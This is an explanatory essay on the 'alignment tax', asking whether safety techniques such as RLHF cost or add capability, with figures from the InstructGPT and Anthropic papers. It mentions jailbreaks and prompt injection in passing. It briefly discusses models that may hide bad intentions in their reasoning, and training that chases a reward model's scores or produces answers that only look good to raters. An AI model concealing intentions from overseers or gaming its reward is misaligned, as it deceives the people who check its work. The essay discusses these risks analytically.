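# Does AI safety work pay for itself? The claim of a negative alignment tax

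## What does it mean to say that safety work pays for itself?

An AI system is aligned when it does what the people responsible for it intend. Aligning a system takes money, time and computing power, and may make it worse at some tasks. Researchers call these added burdens, compared with leaving the system unaligned, the alignment tax or safety tax. Most writers on the subject have assumed that the tax is positive, and have asked how large it will be and whether competing companies will accept it. Since about 2022, some researchers and company executives have argued that the tax can be negative, because some safety techniques make an AI system more useful, or cheaper overall, than it would be without them. If they are right, even a developer with no interest in safety would want to use those techniques.

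The argument is mostly about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and it depends on how developers build them. Developers first train a model to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. The result, called a base model, only continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or five more questions, since people also write lists of questions.

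To turn a pretrained language model into an assistant, most developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect prompts like those users type, pay people to write good responses, and train the model to imitate them. Then they have the model produce several responses to the same prompt and ask raters which one they prefer. They use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict what people will prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model by trial and error until its outputs score well with the reward model. If raters mark down dangerous answers, the model learns to refuse some requests, but if they judge only how well a response carries out the instruction, the result is a helpful-only model, which follows even harmful instructions.

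### The tax and its parts

The wiki of LessWrong, a forum that has hosted much of the discussion of AI alignment, notes that the word "tax" can mislead, since it covers developers' time, extra computing and lost performance as well as money. It describes two extremes. With "No Tax", alignment doesn't reduce performance, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. With "Max Tax", an aligned system loses all of its performance, so the only choice is between an unaligned system and no system. According to the wiki, the truth probably lies between the two. The wiki also lists two responses to the tax from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. Companies and governments can be willing to pay it, or researchers can reduce it, either by favouring algorithms that are easier to align or by making existing ones easier to align. The scale starts at zero, so it leaves out safety measures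 that bring a net benefit.

Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* divides the alignment tax into three parts. Leike then led alignment work at OpenAI, which had recently used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. A performance tax is any drop in the aligned model's performance on a capability compared with the unaligned base model. A development tax is the effort and expense of alignment work, including researchers' time, computing, and pay for the people who rate outputs. His rough guess was that InstructGPT cost 5 to 20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop, and that most of this would have been the same for a model ten times larger or smaller. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a base model and having a version aligned enough to release. This took about nine months for GPT-3, but by the time Leike wrote, OpenAI could reuse its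 code and data to get a fairly good model in three months. He did not expect the saving to last, because the existing pipeline depends on people evaluating the model's work, and future models will do work that people struggle to evaluate.

Technical papers tend to keep the first of these and leave the other two aside. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) the tax is a subtraction:

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}})$$

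Here θ_pre stands for the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) before safety training, θ_safe for the parameters afterwards, and Φ for a score on a set of general tests. A positive result means the model scores worse after safety training. A negative result means it scores better, which is the plainest meaning of a negative alignment tax. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which studies adding synthetic text to a model's training data to improve its later behaviour, measures both loss of general capability and complexity of implementation. Complexity of implementation is a form of development tax, and it is included because developers will more readily adopt a technique that is simple to implement and sacrifices little capability.

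A difference between two test scores is hard to put a price on, so Leike proposed converting it into extra computing. Suppose alignment lowers a model's performance from Z to Z′. The developer can often recover the loss by using more computing on each request, for instance by having the model answer several times and keeping the best answer. If getting back to Z takes T% more computing, the tax is T%. A model that has to attempt every task twice has a tax of 100%.

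The tax is smaller when only some tasks need extra attempts. If a fraction *f* of tasks needs *n* attempts and the rest need one, the total computing is (1 − *f*) + *fn* times the original, and the tax is *f*(*n* − 1). In Leike's example, a tenth of tasks need four attempts, so the total is 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 times the original computing, a tax of 30%. His post gives 40% because he counted all four attempts as extra, although the model would have made one of them anyway, as a reader on LessWrong pointed out.

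The conversion works only if someone, or some program, can pick out the better answer and extra attempts help. They don't help when a restriction rules out a request altogether. Leike's example of a performance tax in the market comes close to this case. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious safety restrictions that made some legitimate uses harder, while its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions and more people adopted them. Leike warned that the products also differed in other ways, so the restrictions may not explain the gap.

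How large a tax a developer can bear depends on the setting. Leike thought even a 10% tax might be prohibitive for companies that sell access to similar models, because customers can switch so easily. A far higher tax could be tolerable outside the market, such as for AI systems that do alignment research. If that research would cost 1% of the next AI system's development budget before tax, a 1,000% tax would bring it to only 11%.

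Leike also allowed for taxes below zero. He wrote that alignment training sometimes raised benchmark scores and made models much easier to use. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to base models of similar size, and probably would have done so even if OpenAI had spent a lot of extra computing on the base models. In such a case the conversion has to be reversed, to give the computing the base model would need to catch up, and there may be no amount that is enough. He added that the comparison did not account for content restrictions, which might carry a tax of their own.

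### The claim that the tax can be negative

In *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024), Berg, Rosenblatt and colleagues turned this possibility into a general thesis. They work at AE Studio, a company that does software engineering and alignment research. They define a negative alignment tax as a situation in which a system's alignment properties make it more capable.

On a graph of performance against alignment, the best combinations available with a given set of techniques form a curve. A developer already on the curve can have more of one only by giving up some of the other. Berg and colleagues accept that this trade-off remains, but they argue that certain techniques move the whole curve outwards, so that the resulting systems are both more capable and more aligned than their unaligned counterparts. A technique can therefore have a negative tax overall even if, once it is in place,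 the last increment of safety still reduces performance.

Their main example is RLHF, which makes large models less toxic and less dangerous, and also better at tasks and conversation. The leading laboratories all use it, and the authors think they do so because they would fall behind without it, not out of concern for safety. They write that GPT-4 is far more useful and far more aligned than its base model. They also cite Anthropic researchers, who reported in 2022 that alignment training improved the capabilities of large models but reduced those of models below about 10 billion parameters.

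Berg and colleagues also cite OpenAI's o1, a model that works through a problem in a written chain of thought before it answers. They took o1 as the strongest evidence to date that rewarding each step of the reasoning, and not only the final answer, improves capability and safety together. They pointed to a fourfold improvement on StrongREJECT, a test of how well a model resists jailbreaks (prompts that people write to get round a model's safety training). However, a reader objected at the time that OpenAI's public documentation did not state whether it had trained o1 in this way, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has since described a policy that is close to the opposite. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he says that the company optimises the outcomes of the reasoning and tries not to supervise the reasoning itself, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there.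 Capability and safety may still have risen together in o1, but it is poor evidence that step-by-step rewards were the cause. Berg and colleagues also mention earlier work that found the same benefit in narrower settings, which Pachocki's account does not contradict.

They are most excited about cooperative AI, which is their least developed example. They suspect that human brains run "prosocial algorithms", the machinery behind empathy and theory of mind (the ability to model what others think and want). If an AI agent's own goals included the interests of the people and agents around it, they reason, it would routinely predict how its decisions affect others, and people would find it easier to trust and work with. They cite no experiment in which such a design raised performance. One reader objected that an agent with goal A must be less capable of achieving A if it also has to serve goal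 B. The authors replied that the interests of others should be part of the agent's goal from the beginning. This answers the objection but changes the comparison, because the cooperative agent now has a different goal and is no longer the original agent with a constraint added.

They also surveyed more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers. About 70% disagreed that researchers should avoid alignment work with some probability of also advancing capabilities, and about 65% disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive. The respondents had expected their colleagues to be much more hostile to capabilities work. But as one reader remarked, both statements are extreme. Someone who thinks nearly every safety measure carries a heavy tax could still disagree that the two are mutually exclusive, so the survey is evidence of the field's attitudes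 but very little evidence of whether the tax is positive or negative.

Berg and colleagues are more cautious than their title suggests. They call the idea "fairly speculative and optimistic". They think RLHF probably won't keep working as models become more capable, and they say that no robust techniques with a negative tax exist in practice. They also warn against safetywashing, which means presenting capability gains as safety work when they don't really improve alignment. They argue for looking for such techniques anyway because they think competition is too strong to resist.

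### Later statements

AE Studio made a stronger claim in February 2025. *Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI*, an essay on how to win over policymakers in Washington, concedes that not every technique will produce a negative tax but argues that alignment is, on balance, not a cost. It compares alignment with solar power, whose price fell from $100 per watt in the 1970s to less than $0.30 after decades of investment. The company's own site has a version that opens in the same words, *Alignment can be the "Military-Grade Engineering" of AI* (Rosenblatt, 2025), with a title that suits a different audience.

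The support for this is a list of ten research papers. Several fit the thesis fairly well, such as Aligner, a small add-on model that corrects a larger model's answers and improves both helpfulness and harmlessness. But four of the ten are methods for getting better results on mathematics, commonsense or planning problems, and their summaries include no test of harmful or disobedient behaviour. Another paper averages a model's weights from before and after RLHF to limit the tax that RLHF imposes, which is evidence of a small positive tax. The list shows that techniques with some connection to alignment can raise performance, but it is much weaker evidence that making a model safer does so.

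AE Studio has since rejected its own leading example, RLHF. Its current site groups RLHF with refusal training (teaching a model to decline certain requests) and output classifiers (separate programs that screen what a model produces), and argues that all three shape a model's behaviour without aligning the model underneath. AE Studio still ties alignment to capability, but for a different reason. In 2024 it argued that companies would adopt safety work that also made models more capable. It now argues that as models go on learning after release, further improvement will strip out any alignment that does not also make them more capable.

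Executives at the laboratories have made a more commercial version of the claim. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sees "synergies" between the company's safety work and the trust and reliability that business customers want. Kate Jensen, who runs its Americas business, said customers want to know whether the model does what they asked it to do. An executive at Salesforce, a business-software company, told Kahn that its customers in finance and health care had pressed for a closer relationship with Anthropic because they felt its model was more secure. These people sell or resell the product, and Kahn attributes Anthropic's growth largely to Claude's better performance at work businesses care about, especially coding. The sales figures cannot show how much of the growth came from safety and how much from performance.

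By 2026 Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, saw a limit to the alignment between safety and business. She told a Stanford audience that the two had been completely in alignment until recently, because businesses are averse to risk, but that there was now a tension over time (McDowell, 2026). Anthropic had held back what it calls a Mythos-class model from general release because of its potential for cyber warfare. Customers wanted the model, and the company told them that it needed to wait until others had patched their software.

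In a September 2026 essay, Pachocki called progress on alignment and monitoring "very intertwined" with general AI progress. He gave an example of each helping the other. RLHF, an alignment technique, was key to the first AI assistants, and researchers could read a model's chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour only because they had first made models reason better. He also wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, so in his view this connection has not produced enough safety by itself.

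### Control and limitation

Jensen's reliable assistant and the model that Anthropic held back are both products of safety work, but customers can buy only the first. *Positive Alignment*, by Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, separates two aims of existing safety work. Harm avoidance means preventing hazardous outputs and uses. Controllability means getting a system to do what the user wants and keeping it open to human steering, constraint and override. The paper calls filtering and refusal "inherently subtractive" because both are concerned only with what a model should not do.

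A controllability measure makes a model do what its operators intend more reliably and stay within what they allow. It can earn money directly, because reliability is part of what customers buy. A capability-limiting measure removes something the model could otherwise do, or withholds it from some or all users. Somebody might have wanted that capability, so any return must come from elsewhere, such as an avoided accident or a buyer who wants the limit. A bank, for example, has its own reasons not to want hate speech from its customer-facing chatbot, whatever a customer types.

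Laukkonen and colleagues list a third aim, robustness, or resistance to attacks. Protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, keeps the model working for its operator. But robustness also includes protection against jailbreaks, which are users' attempts to get around the model's limits.

RLHF does not belong wholly to either type. Laukkonen and colleagues observe that it trains a model towards whatever people prefer, not towards any particular set of values. A reader made the same point about GPT-4, arguing that training the base model to answer questions made it more useful and arguably more dangerous, while training it to withhold dangerous answers made it less dangerous and perhaps slightly less useful. The combined result can show that the whole package is worth having, but the part that prevents harm could still carry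 a positive tax. Pachocki makes a related distinction within alignment, between goal alignment (whether the AI tries to accomplish the goal it has been set) and value alignment (whether it holds to general principles in unfamiliar or adversarial situations). He describes work on goal alignment as extremely relevant in practice, but says the long-term importance lies with value alignment.

### The baseline

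The sign of the tax also depends on what one subtracts from what. Leike's definition and the one in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* both start from the model as it stands before alignment training. One can instead start from a helpful-only model. The two are connected by simple arithmetic:

$$\Phi(\text{base}) - \Phi(\text{final}) = [\Phi(\text{base}) - \Phi(\text{helpful-only})] + [\Phi(\text{helpful-only}) - \Phi(\text{final})]$$

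The first bracket is the effect of teaching the model to follow instructions, and the second is the effect of everything the developer adds to prevent harm. Suppose the base model scores 20 for usefulness, the helpful-only model 80 and the released model 76. Measured against the base model, the tax is 20 − 76 = −56, a large gain. Measured against the helpful-only model, it is 80 − 76 = 4, a small loss. Both figures are correct, but a company deciding whether to add refusals needs the second.

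This was the main objection to Berg and colleagues in the discussion under their post. One reader argued that if a laboratory told its raters to prefer helpful responses and ignore harmlessness, the model's capabilities would probably improve, so the apparent negative tax on RLHF hides a positive one. Berg and colleagues answered that GPT-4 differs from its base model in far more than what it refuses to say. That is true, but it concerns the first bracket. Their summary defines the tax relative to an "equally capable but unaligned" system, and by their account GPT-4's base model is much less capable than GPT-4.

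An even stricter baseline is the best other use of the same money. Another reader pointed out that if a laboratory knows a cheaper way to raise capabilities than through alignment, then money spent on alignment is a positive tax even when the model improves. Berg and colleagues accepted this test and replied that some alignment techniques might be the most cost-effective way to improve certain capabilities, but nobody in the exchange offered figures.

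### Whose costs

Leike's three taxes fall partly on different people. The developer pays for the alignment work. Customers get the weaker performance, and the developer loses revenue when they leave. Delay hurts both, since customers have to wait and the developer misses out on sales. This accounting mostly leaves out the public, which bears much of the harm from unsafe systems and gets much of the benefit from safeguards that work.

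Whether safety work pays for itself can depend on whose gains and losses one counts. In Daniela Amodei's example, Anthropic gave up sales and its customers gave up access, so the tax was positive for both. The gain went to people whose software was open to attack, most of whom pay Anthropic nothing. The delay's total benefits might still outweigh its losses, but she did not estimate either, and the gain would not show up in any benchmark or in Anthropic's revenue.

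Safety work can also benefit companies and harm everyone else. A critic of Berg and colleagues argued that RLHF makes AI more economically valuable and so encourages the production of more AI, which leaves the public worse off as long as the deeper problem of alignment remains unsolved. Berg and colleagues replied that the world is moving towards more powerful AI regardless. Another reader noted that alignment work can make AI more useful on average even if safe advanced AI remains harder to build than dangerous advanced AI. Berg and colleagues agreed that improving capabilities through alignment research does not necessarily make safe AI easier to build than dangerous AI.

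## Did reinforcement learning from human feedback return more than it cost?

The case for a negative alignment tax relies most on RLHF, and much of the evidence on RLHF comes from experiments that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2022. The models are several generations old, but both companies compared the tuned model with the model it started from, on the same tests, and reported losses as well as gains. The results therefore show where RLHF helped and where it hurt.

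### How the training works

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT from GPT-3. About 40 contractors, picked with a screening test, first wrote good responses to prompts. Some of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier models on OpenAI's website, and the contractors wrote the others. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 to imitate the responses, using about 13,000 prompts. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, already produces a working assistant, so a developer could stop there.

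OpenAI went on to build a reward model. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine responses. Ranking nine responses settles 36 pairs at once, so it yields comparisons much faster than asking about one pair at a time. The reward model reads a prompt and a response and gives the response a number, *r*. OpenAI trained it so that the numbers predict the contractors' choices by this rule:

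$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If two responses have the same reward, the reward model predicts that a contractor is equally likely to choose either. A gap of 1 means a 73% chance that the contractor chooses the response with the higher reward, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Only the gaps matter, so OpenAI shifted the scale to give the responses the contractors wrote an average reward of zero.

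For the last step, reinforcement learning against the reward model, OpenAI used an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation), another 31,000 prompts and no new human judgements. The danger is that the reward model only approximates what people like. A language model that trains against it for long enough can find answers that score well and that people would reject. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the supervised model, so that training maximised the average of

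$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here *x* is the prompt and *y* is the answer. The two π terms are the probabilities that the model in training and the supervised model assign to that answer, and β, which OpenAI set to 0.02, is the strength of the penalty. If training makes an answer 1,000 times as likely as it was under the supervised model, its reward falls by 0.02 × ln(1,000), or about 0.14.

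*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a somewhat simpler recipe used at Anthropic, which skipped the supervised step on human-written answers. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model and, at each turn, chose between two possible replies. Anthropic trained reward models of up to 52 billion parameters on these choices, while OpenAI had used a 6-billion-parameter reward model throughout. Anthropic also retrained roughly every week on conversations with its newest models, so that the reward model would learn from better answers than the original model could produce.

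### Raters' gains and benchmark losses

In its main test, OpenAI asked contractors to compare answers to prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. The contractors preferred answers from InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, plus or minus 3 percentage points.

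A base model's answers depend heavily on how the user words the request, so Ouyang and colleagues also tried to improve GPT-3's answers with a better prompt. Two of them each spent an hour looking for an opening text that would make GPT-3 follow instructions, and they used the reward model to choose the best one. With that text before every request, GPT-3 came closer to InstructGPT, though contractors still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. A couple of hours of prompt writing therefore recovered a fair part of InstructGPT's gain over plain GPT-3.

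A second group, who had produced none of the training data, chose InstructGPT about as often as the contractors OpenAI had trained it to please. The result also held on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, not just on those written for instruction-following models. InstructGPT was also more dependable in ways that a business would notice. On tasks where the answer should come only from material in the prompt, such as summaries, it invented information 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. It also kept more often to explicit limits, such as a maximum number of paragraphs.

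The losses appeared on public benchmarks. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt includes a few solved examples. SQuAD and DROP consist of questions about a passage, and DROP's questions often require counting or arithmetic. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most sensible continuation of a text. The translation score measures overlap with a human translation.

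| Test | GPT-3 | After supervised tuning | After RLHF | After RLHF with pretraining text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

The third column of scores shows the alignment tax that RLHF imposed by default. The translation score fell by a third and the SQuAD score by a quarter. Ouyang and colleagues wanted to remove this loss because lower scores would give people a reason to use the unaligned model for these tasks.

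To recover the lost scores, they mixed the updates that raised the reward with further training on ordinary text from GPT-3's original training data, using eight such passages for every answer that the reward model scored. This doubled the training time and hardly changed how often contractors preferred the result. With solved examples in the prompt, the model matched GPT-3 on SQuAD and beat it on HellaSwag, but stayed a little below it on DROP and translation. Raising the penalty for moving away from the original model did not work. In trials on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, even a penalty 100 times the usual one did not restore the scores, and it cut the reward sharply.

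The repair was much less complete when the prompt contained no solved examples. The SQuAD score fell from 64.3 to 43.7 and recovered to 59.9. The DROP score fell from 27.5 to 13.1 and recovered only to 15.2, so the final InstructGPT still scored 45% lower than GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues described RLHF as a low-tax technique, which is fair for the tests as a group but not for DROP in this setting.

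How much such a loss matters depends on what people use the model for. Questions and classification made up about 18% of requests from OpenAI's customers, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Public benchmarks favoured questions and classification because a program can mark the answers. RLHF therefore worsened performance mostly on tasks that customers requested less often, and improved it on those they requested most. A customer who used GPT-3 only to translate French would have got a worse model.

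### Model size

Anthropic's study is the usual source for the claim that RLHF makes large models more capable in general, not only more pleasant to use. Bai and colleagues averaged accuracy over seven benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and language, before and after RLHF, for models of different sizes. Small models became less accurate, losses the researchers called severe alignment taxes. At 13 and 52 billion parameters, the tuned models did better than their base models without solved examples in the prompt, and about equally well with them. The only exception among the individual tests was TriviaQA, which tests recall of facts.

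These gains came without the pretraining text that OpenAI had needed. Bai and colleagues suggested that larger models take on new training more effectively and lose less of what they already know. But size can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, more than three times the size of Anthropic's largest, lost performance without that text. On HellaSwag, a test both companies used, RLHF without pretraining text lowered OpenAI's score and raised Anthropic's. The companies also used different feedback data and training methods, and only OpenAI tested translation and reading comprehension. A result from either company is therefore weak evidence about what RLHF does to models in general.

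Two features of Anthropic's study may also make the pattern with model size look cleaner than it is. Crowdworkers produced the feedback by talking with 52-billion-parameter models, so the data suited large models better than small ones. The researchers listed the possible answers in the text of each multiple-choice question, which tends to help large models and hurt small ones. They warned that this could make the improvement with size look misleadingly sudden.

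The gain disappeared when the prompt included solved examples, which suggests that RLHF helped the model infer what kind of answer the user wanted. A base model can infer this from several solved questions but has to guess without them. On this reading, RLHF added no knowledge but made the model more likely to use what it already had. Bai and colleagues offered a similar explanation for their programming result. They took models that already had extra training on Python code and gave them RLHF on ordinary conversation, with no code in it. The models then did better on a programming test, presumably because they followed instructions better in general.

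In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) took a small, openly available model with 3 billion parameters, tuned it to follow instructions, and then trained it on Anthropic's feedback data. In each round the model wrote 32 answers to each of about 2,000 prompts, and the researchers trained it on the answer with the highest reward for each prompt. As the reward rose, scores for translation and reading comprehension kept falling, while scores for common sense rose at first and then fell. Their baseline was the model after instruction tuning, so the tax they measured excludes any gains or losses from that earlier step.

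The result fits Anthropic's finding for small models and shows that the tax depends on how far the developer takes the training. Training for longer makes the model more agreeable but makes it forget more. Lin and colleagues tried several standard ways to prevent forgetting, including early stopping and penalties for changing the parameters, and nearly all of them also lowered the model's reward somewhat.

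The best trade-off came from averaging, which sets each parameter between its values before and after RLHF and needs no further reinforcement learning. A refined version, which uses different proportions in different parts of the network, improved the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr on everything Lin and colleagues measured. Its reading score rose from 37.5 to 38.9, its translation score from 36.6 to 37.2, and its win rate against GPT-4's answers, as judged by GPT-4, from 8.1% to 9.3%. The gains are small, and Lin and colleagues say that the tax remains, but the results mean that some of it came from training further than was useful.

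Averaging has a practical advantage over OpenAI's remedy of adding pretraining text, since few outsiders have the text on which a company trained its model. The researchers had this text for their 3-billion-parameter model, so they could compare the two methods. Adding pretraining text worked better than averaging on reading comprehension and worse on common sense and translation. The researchers used four times as much pretraining text as feedback data, but this was only about 0.03% of the original training text, so it probably included little or nothing relevant to many abilities.

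### The account for InstructGPT

Pretraining the largest GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computing, according to Ouyang and colleagues. One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations a second for a full day. Supervised tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and RLHF with pretraining text mixed in took 60, which together come to 1.8% of the computing used for pretraining.

Computing for the final tuning runs was the smaller part of the cost. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike guessed that the whole project cost 5 to 20% as much as developing GPT-3. Even if pretraining had accounted for all of GPT-3's development cost, the final tuning runs would have cost only 1.8% of that amount. At least 3.2%, and perhaps more than 18%, must then have gone to contractors, researchers, software and experimental runs.

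Leike expected the project to cost roughly the same for a model ten times as expensive to develop, which would have reduced the tax from 5 to 20% of the model's cost to 0.5 to 2%. For a model a tenth as expensive, the same project would have cost 50 to 200% as much as the model itself. Leike added that in practice companies put more effort into aligning their larger models, because the larger investment justifies a larger team, so the percentage falls more slowly as models grow. Together with Anthropic's results, this suggests that a small developer would have paid proportionally more for RLHF and benefited less from it.

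The delay was nine months at first and later three. It built up because each training step needs the result of the one before, and any step could take several attempts.

The cost of the delay depends on whether the company sells the base model in the meantime. Suppose the base model earns *b* a month and the tuned model would earn *t*. A company that sells the base model during the delay loses nothing compared with never aligning the model. A company that withholds the base model for nine months loses 9*b* and needs 9*b*/(*t* − *b*) months of tuned-model sales to recover the loss. If the tuned model earns twice as much as the base model, recovery takes nine months, or three months after a three-month delay. OpenAI was in the first position, since customers could already use GPT-3 through OpenAI's programming interface. Their use of its early instruction-following models also supplied many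 of the prompts for InstructGPT.

In return for these costs, contractors preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, though it had less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. The computing needed to produce each word rises roughly with the number of parameters, so the smaller model cost about 1% as much to run. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on aligning existing models was then more cost-effective than training larger ones.

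Reinforcement learning from human feedback compares well even with the strictest baseline, the best other use of the same money. OpenAI could have spent an extra 5 to 20% on pretraining instead. But contractors rated the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT above a base model more than 100 times larger, so a modestly larger GPT-3 could not have come close in their ratings. The return would be lower for a developer whose customers mainly wanted translation or answers to questions about documents, where InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3 or did worse.

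### Costs that the usual scores miss

RLHF narrows what a model is likely to produce. Bai and colleagues noticed this when they tried to measure gender bias. After "The CEO was a", their RLHF models were less than a tenth as likely as the untuned ones to continue with a gendered word such as "father". They couldn't use the test in that form because too few answers contained the words they meant to count. Narrower output also made the next round of training harder, since crowdworkers learn little from comparing two nearly identical replies. Anthropic partly dealt with this by giving crowdworkers several versions of the model at once, from different stages of training.

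The InstructGPT experiments give a rough measure of this loss of variety and suggest that reinforcement learning isn't its only cause. Ouyang and colleagues gave their models pairs of sentences that differed only in a pronoun and recorded how likely each model found the two versions. They report the result as entropy, which is 1 bit when a model finds both equally likely and 0 when it is certain of one. GPT-3 averaged 0.735 bits, which corresponds to a split of about 79 to 21. Supervised tuning lowered the average to 0.503, or about 89 to 11. The RLHF model averaged 0.618, and with pretraining text mixed into its training it averaged 0.737, almost exactly GPT-3's level. When the prompt asked for a respectful answer, however, InstructGPT was more certain than GPT-3. People who value a base model for its variety may therefore lose more from supervised tuning than from reinforcement learning.

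A second hidden drawback is poor calibration. A reward model is well calibrated if, for example, people choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time when the model predicts 73%. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models became less well calibrated as scores rose, and training pushes the language model toward high scores. To measure the effect, they split their feedback data in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, and trained a language model against only one of them. The two reward models gave it similar scores for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used in training gave it higher scores than the other did, so part of its apparent progress was no longer real. Crowdworkers' ratings also improved by less than the reward models predicted.

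When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that the result could not be predicted accurately and listed factors that might matter, such as the size of the ball. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it hedged partly because they had told the contractors who rated its answers to reward humility about what one knows. The habit also had a benefit. When told to say "I have no comment" if unsure, the RLHF models were more likely than GPT-3 to do so instead of stating something false.

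Critics in the alignment field object that RLHF may hide problems without solving them. It trains a model to produce what looks good to raters, and some answers look good but aren't, so a company might trust a model more than it should. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, answered that developers can still train models without RLHF for study, and that without RLHF, companies would use other superficial fixes for most of the same problems. He also saw a benefit to research that sales figures would not include, because researchers need a working version of the simple method before they can find out where it fails and test something better.

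### Would supervised tuning have done as well?

The account so far credits RLHF with every difference between InstructGPT and GPT-3. In early 2023, Christiano argued that this is too generous, because imitating good answers worked nearly as well, other makeshift techniques could fix many of the obvious faults, and RLHF didn't yet matter much to companies' revenue. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed. He argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, which had just become a sensation. This was part of a larger debate over whether work on RLHF had sped up investment in AI.

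Christiano replied that ChatGPT had other advantages. It was easy to try, its underlying model had improved since GPT-3, and OpenAI had built it to talk directly with the public, whereas earlier models were mainly tools for software developers. He thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar reception if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations.

Both sides pointed to two OpenAI models that shared an underlying model. Text-davinci-002 learned by imitating the model outputs that human reviewers had rated highest, while text-davinci-003 was trained with full RLHF. Christiano had seen direct comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was better by a real but modest amount. A developer who had used the models most days for a year said that the great improvement had come with text-davinci-002, and that the gain from there to text-davinci-003 was much less clear. Another user found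 text-davinci-002 unimpressive in conversation and ChatGPT clearly better. OpenAI may have trained the two models on different data, which makes the comparison less reliable. Text-davinci-002 also learned from human ratings, so the comparison can show at most that developers can do without reinforcement learning, not that they can do without human feedback.

Habryka's other example was the chatbot that Microsoft added to its search engine Bing in early 2023, which became notorious for hostile behaviour. As an outsider, he guessed that Microsoft had used supervised tuning and ended up with a product it couldn't sell. Others in the discussion thought Microsoft had done the tuning badly, since the chatbot repeated itself in a way that OpenAI's supervised models did not. One of them suggested that the two methods may differ little in the quality of their good answers and more in how well they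 prevent bad ones. A large company worried about its reputation would notice that difference, even though ordinary benchmarks would not measure it.

InstructGPT offers a better-controlled comparison than either example, because OpenAI tested models of the same size from the same GPT-3 family. Contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the supervised model, which learned only by imitation, 73% of the time. Under the rule the reward model uses to relate preferences to rewards, that is a reward gap of about 1.0, while InstructGPT's 85% preference over GPT-3 is a gap of about 1.73. Supervised tuning would then account for roughly 40% of the improvement and reinforcement learning for the other 60%, though preferences don't follow the rule exactly. By the same arithmetic, the two-hour search for a good prompt improved GPT-3 about as much as supervised tuning did, although Ouyang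 and colleagues ranked supervised tuning higher in their overall results.

Supervised tuning improved the model more per unit of computing, using 4.9 petaflop/s-days against 60 for reinforcement learning, but both figures are so small beside pretraining that a company with paying customers would have little reason to stop at supervised tuning. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gap in quality better supervised data could have closed. OpenAI's supervised model learned from about 13,000 prompts, many of them written by contractors, and Christiano's claim was about imitation done well. Habryka answered that good examples are laborious to produce and give a developer less control over what the model avoids saying, whereas a rater can recognise a bad answer without having to write a good one.

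If Christiano is right, some of RLHF's negative tax should be credited to supervised tuning, which also teaches a model to do what its users want and so also counts as alignment work by most definitions. But researchers with no particular interest in alignment were already tuning models on instructions. Ouyang and colleagues tested two collections of such data, FLAN and T0, which pair standard language tasks with written instructions. GPT-3 tuned on either did better than plain GPT-3 and about as well as GPT-3 with a good prompt. Contractors still preferred InstructGPT 78% of the time over the FLAN model and 79% over the T0 model, so human feedback on real customers' requests added something that those collections had not. The part of the gain that any company would have got from ordinary instruction tuning is a return on product development, even if the company calls it alignment work.

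## Did the gain come from following instructions or from refusing harmful requests?

InstructGPT learned from human feedback to do what people asked, but OpenAI did not train it to turn requests down. Bai and colleagues, comparing their work with OpenAI's, said that OpenAI's included no harmlessness training. Ouyang and colleagues still wanted their models to be harmless as well as helpful, and they measured how often the models produced toxic text. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but more toxic text than GPT-3 when prompted to be as biased as possible.

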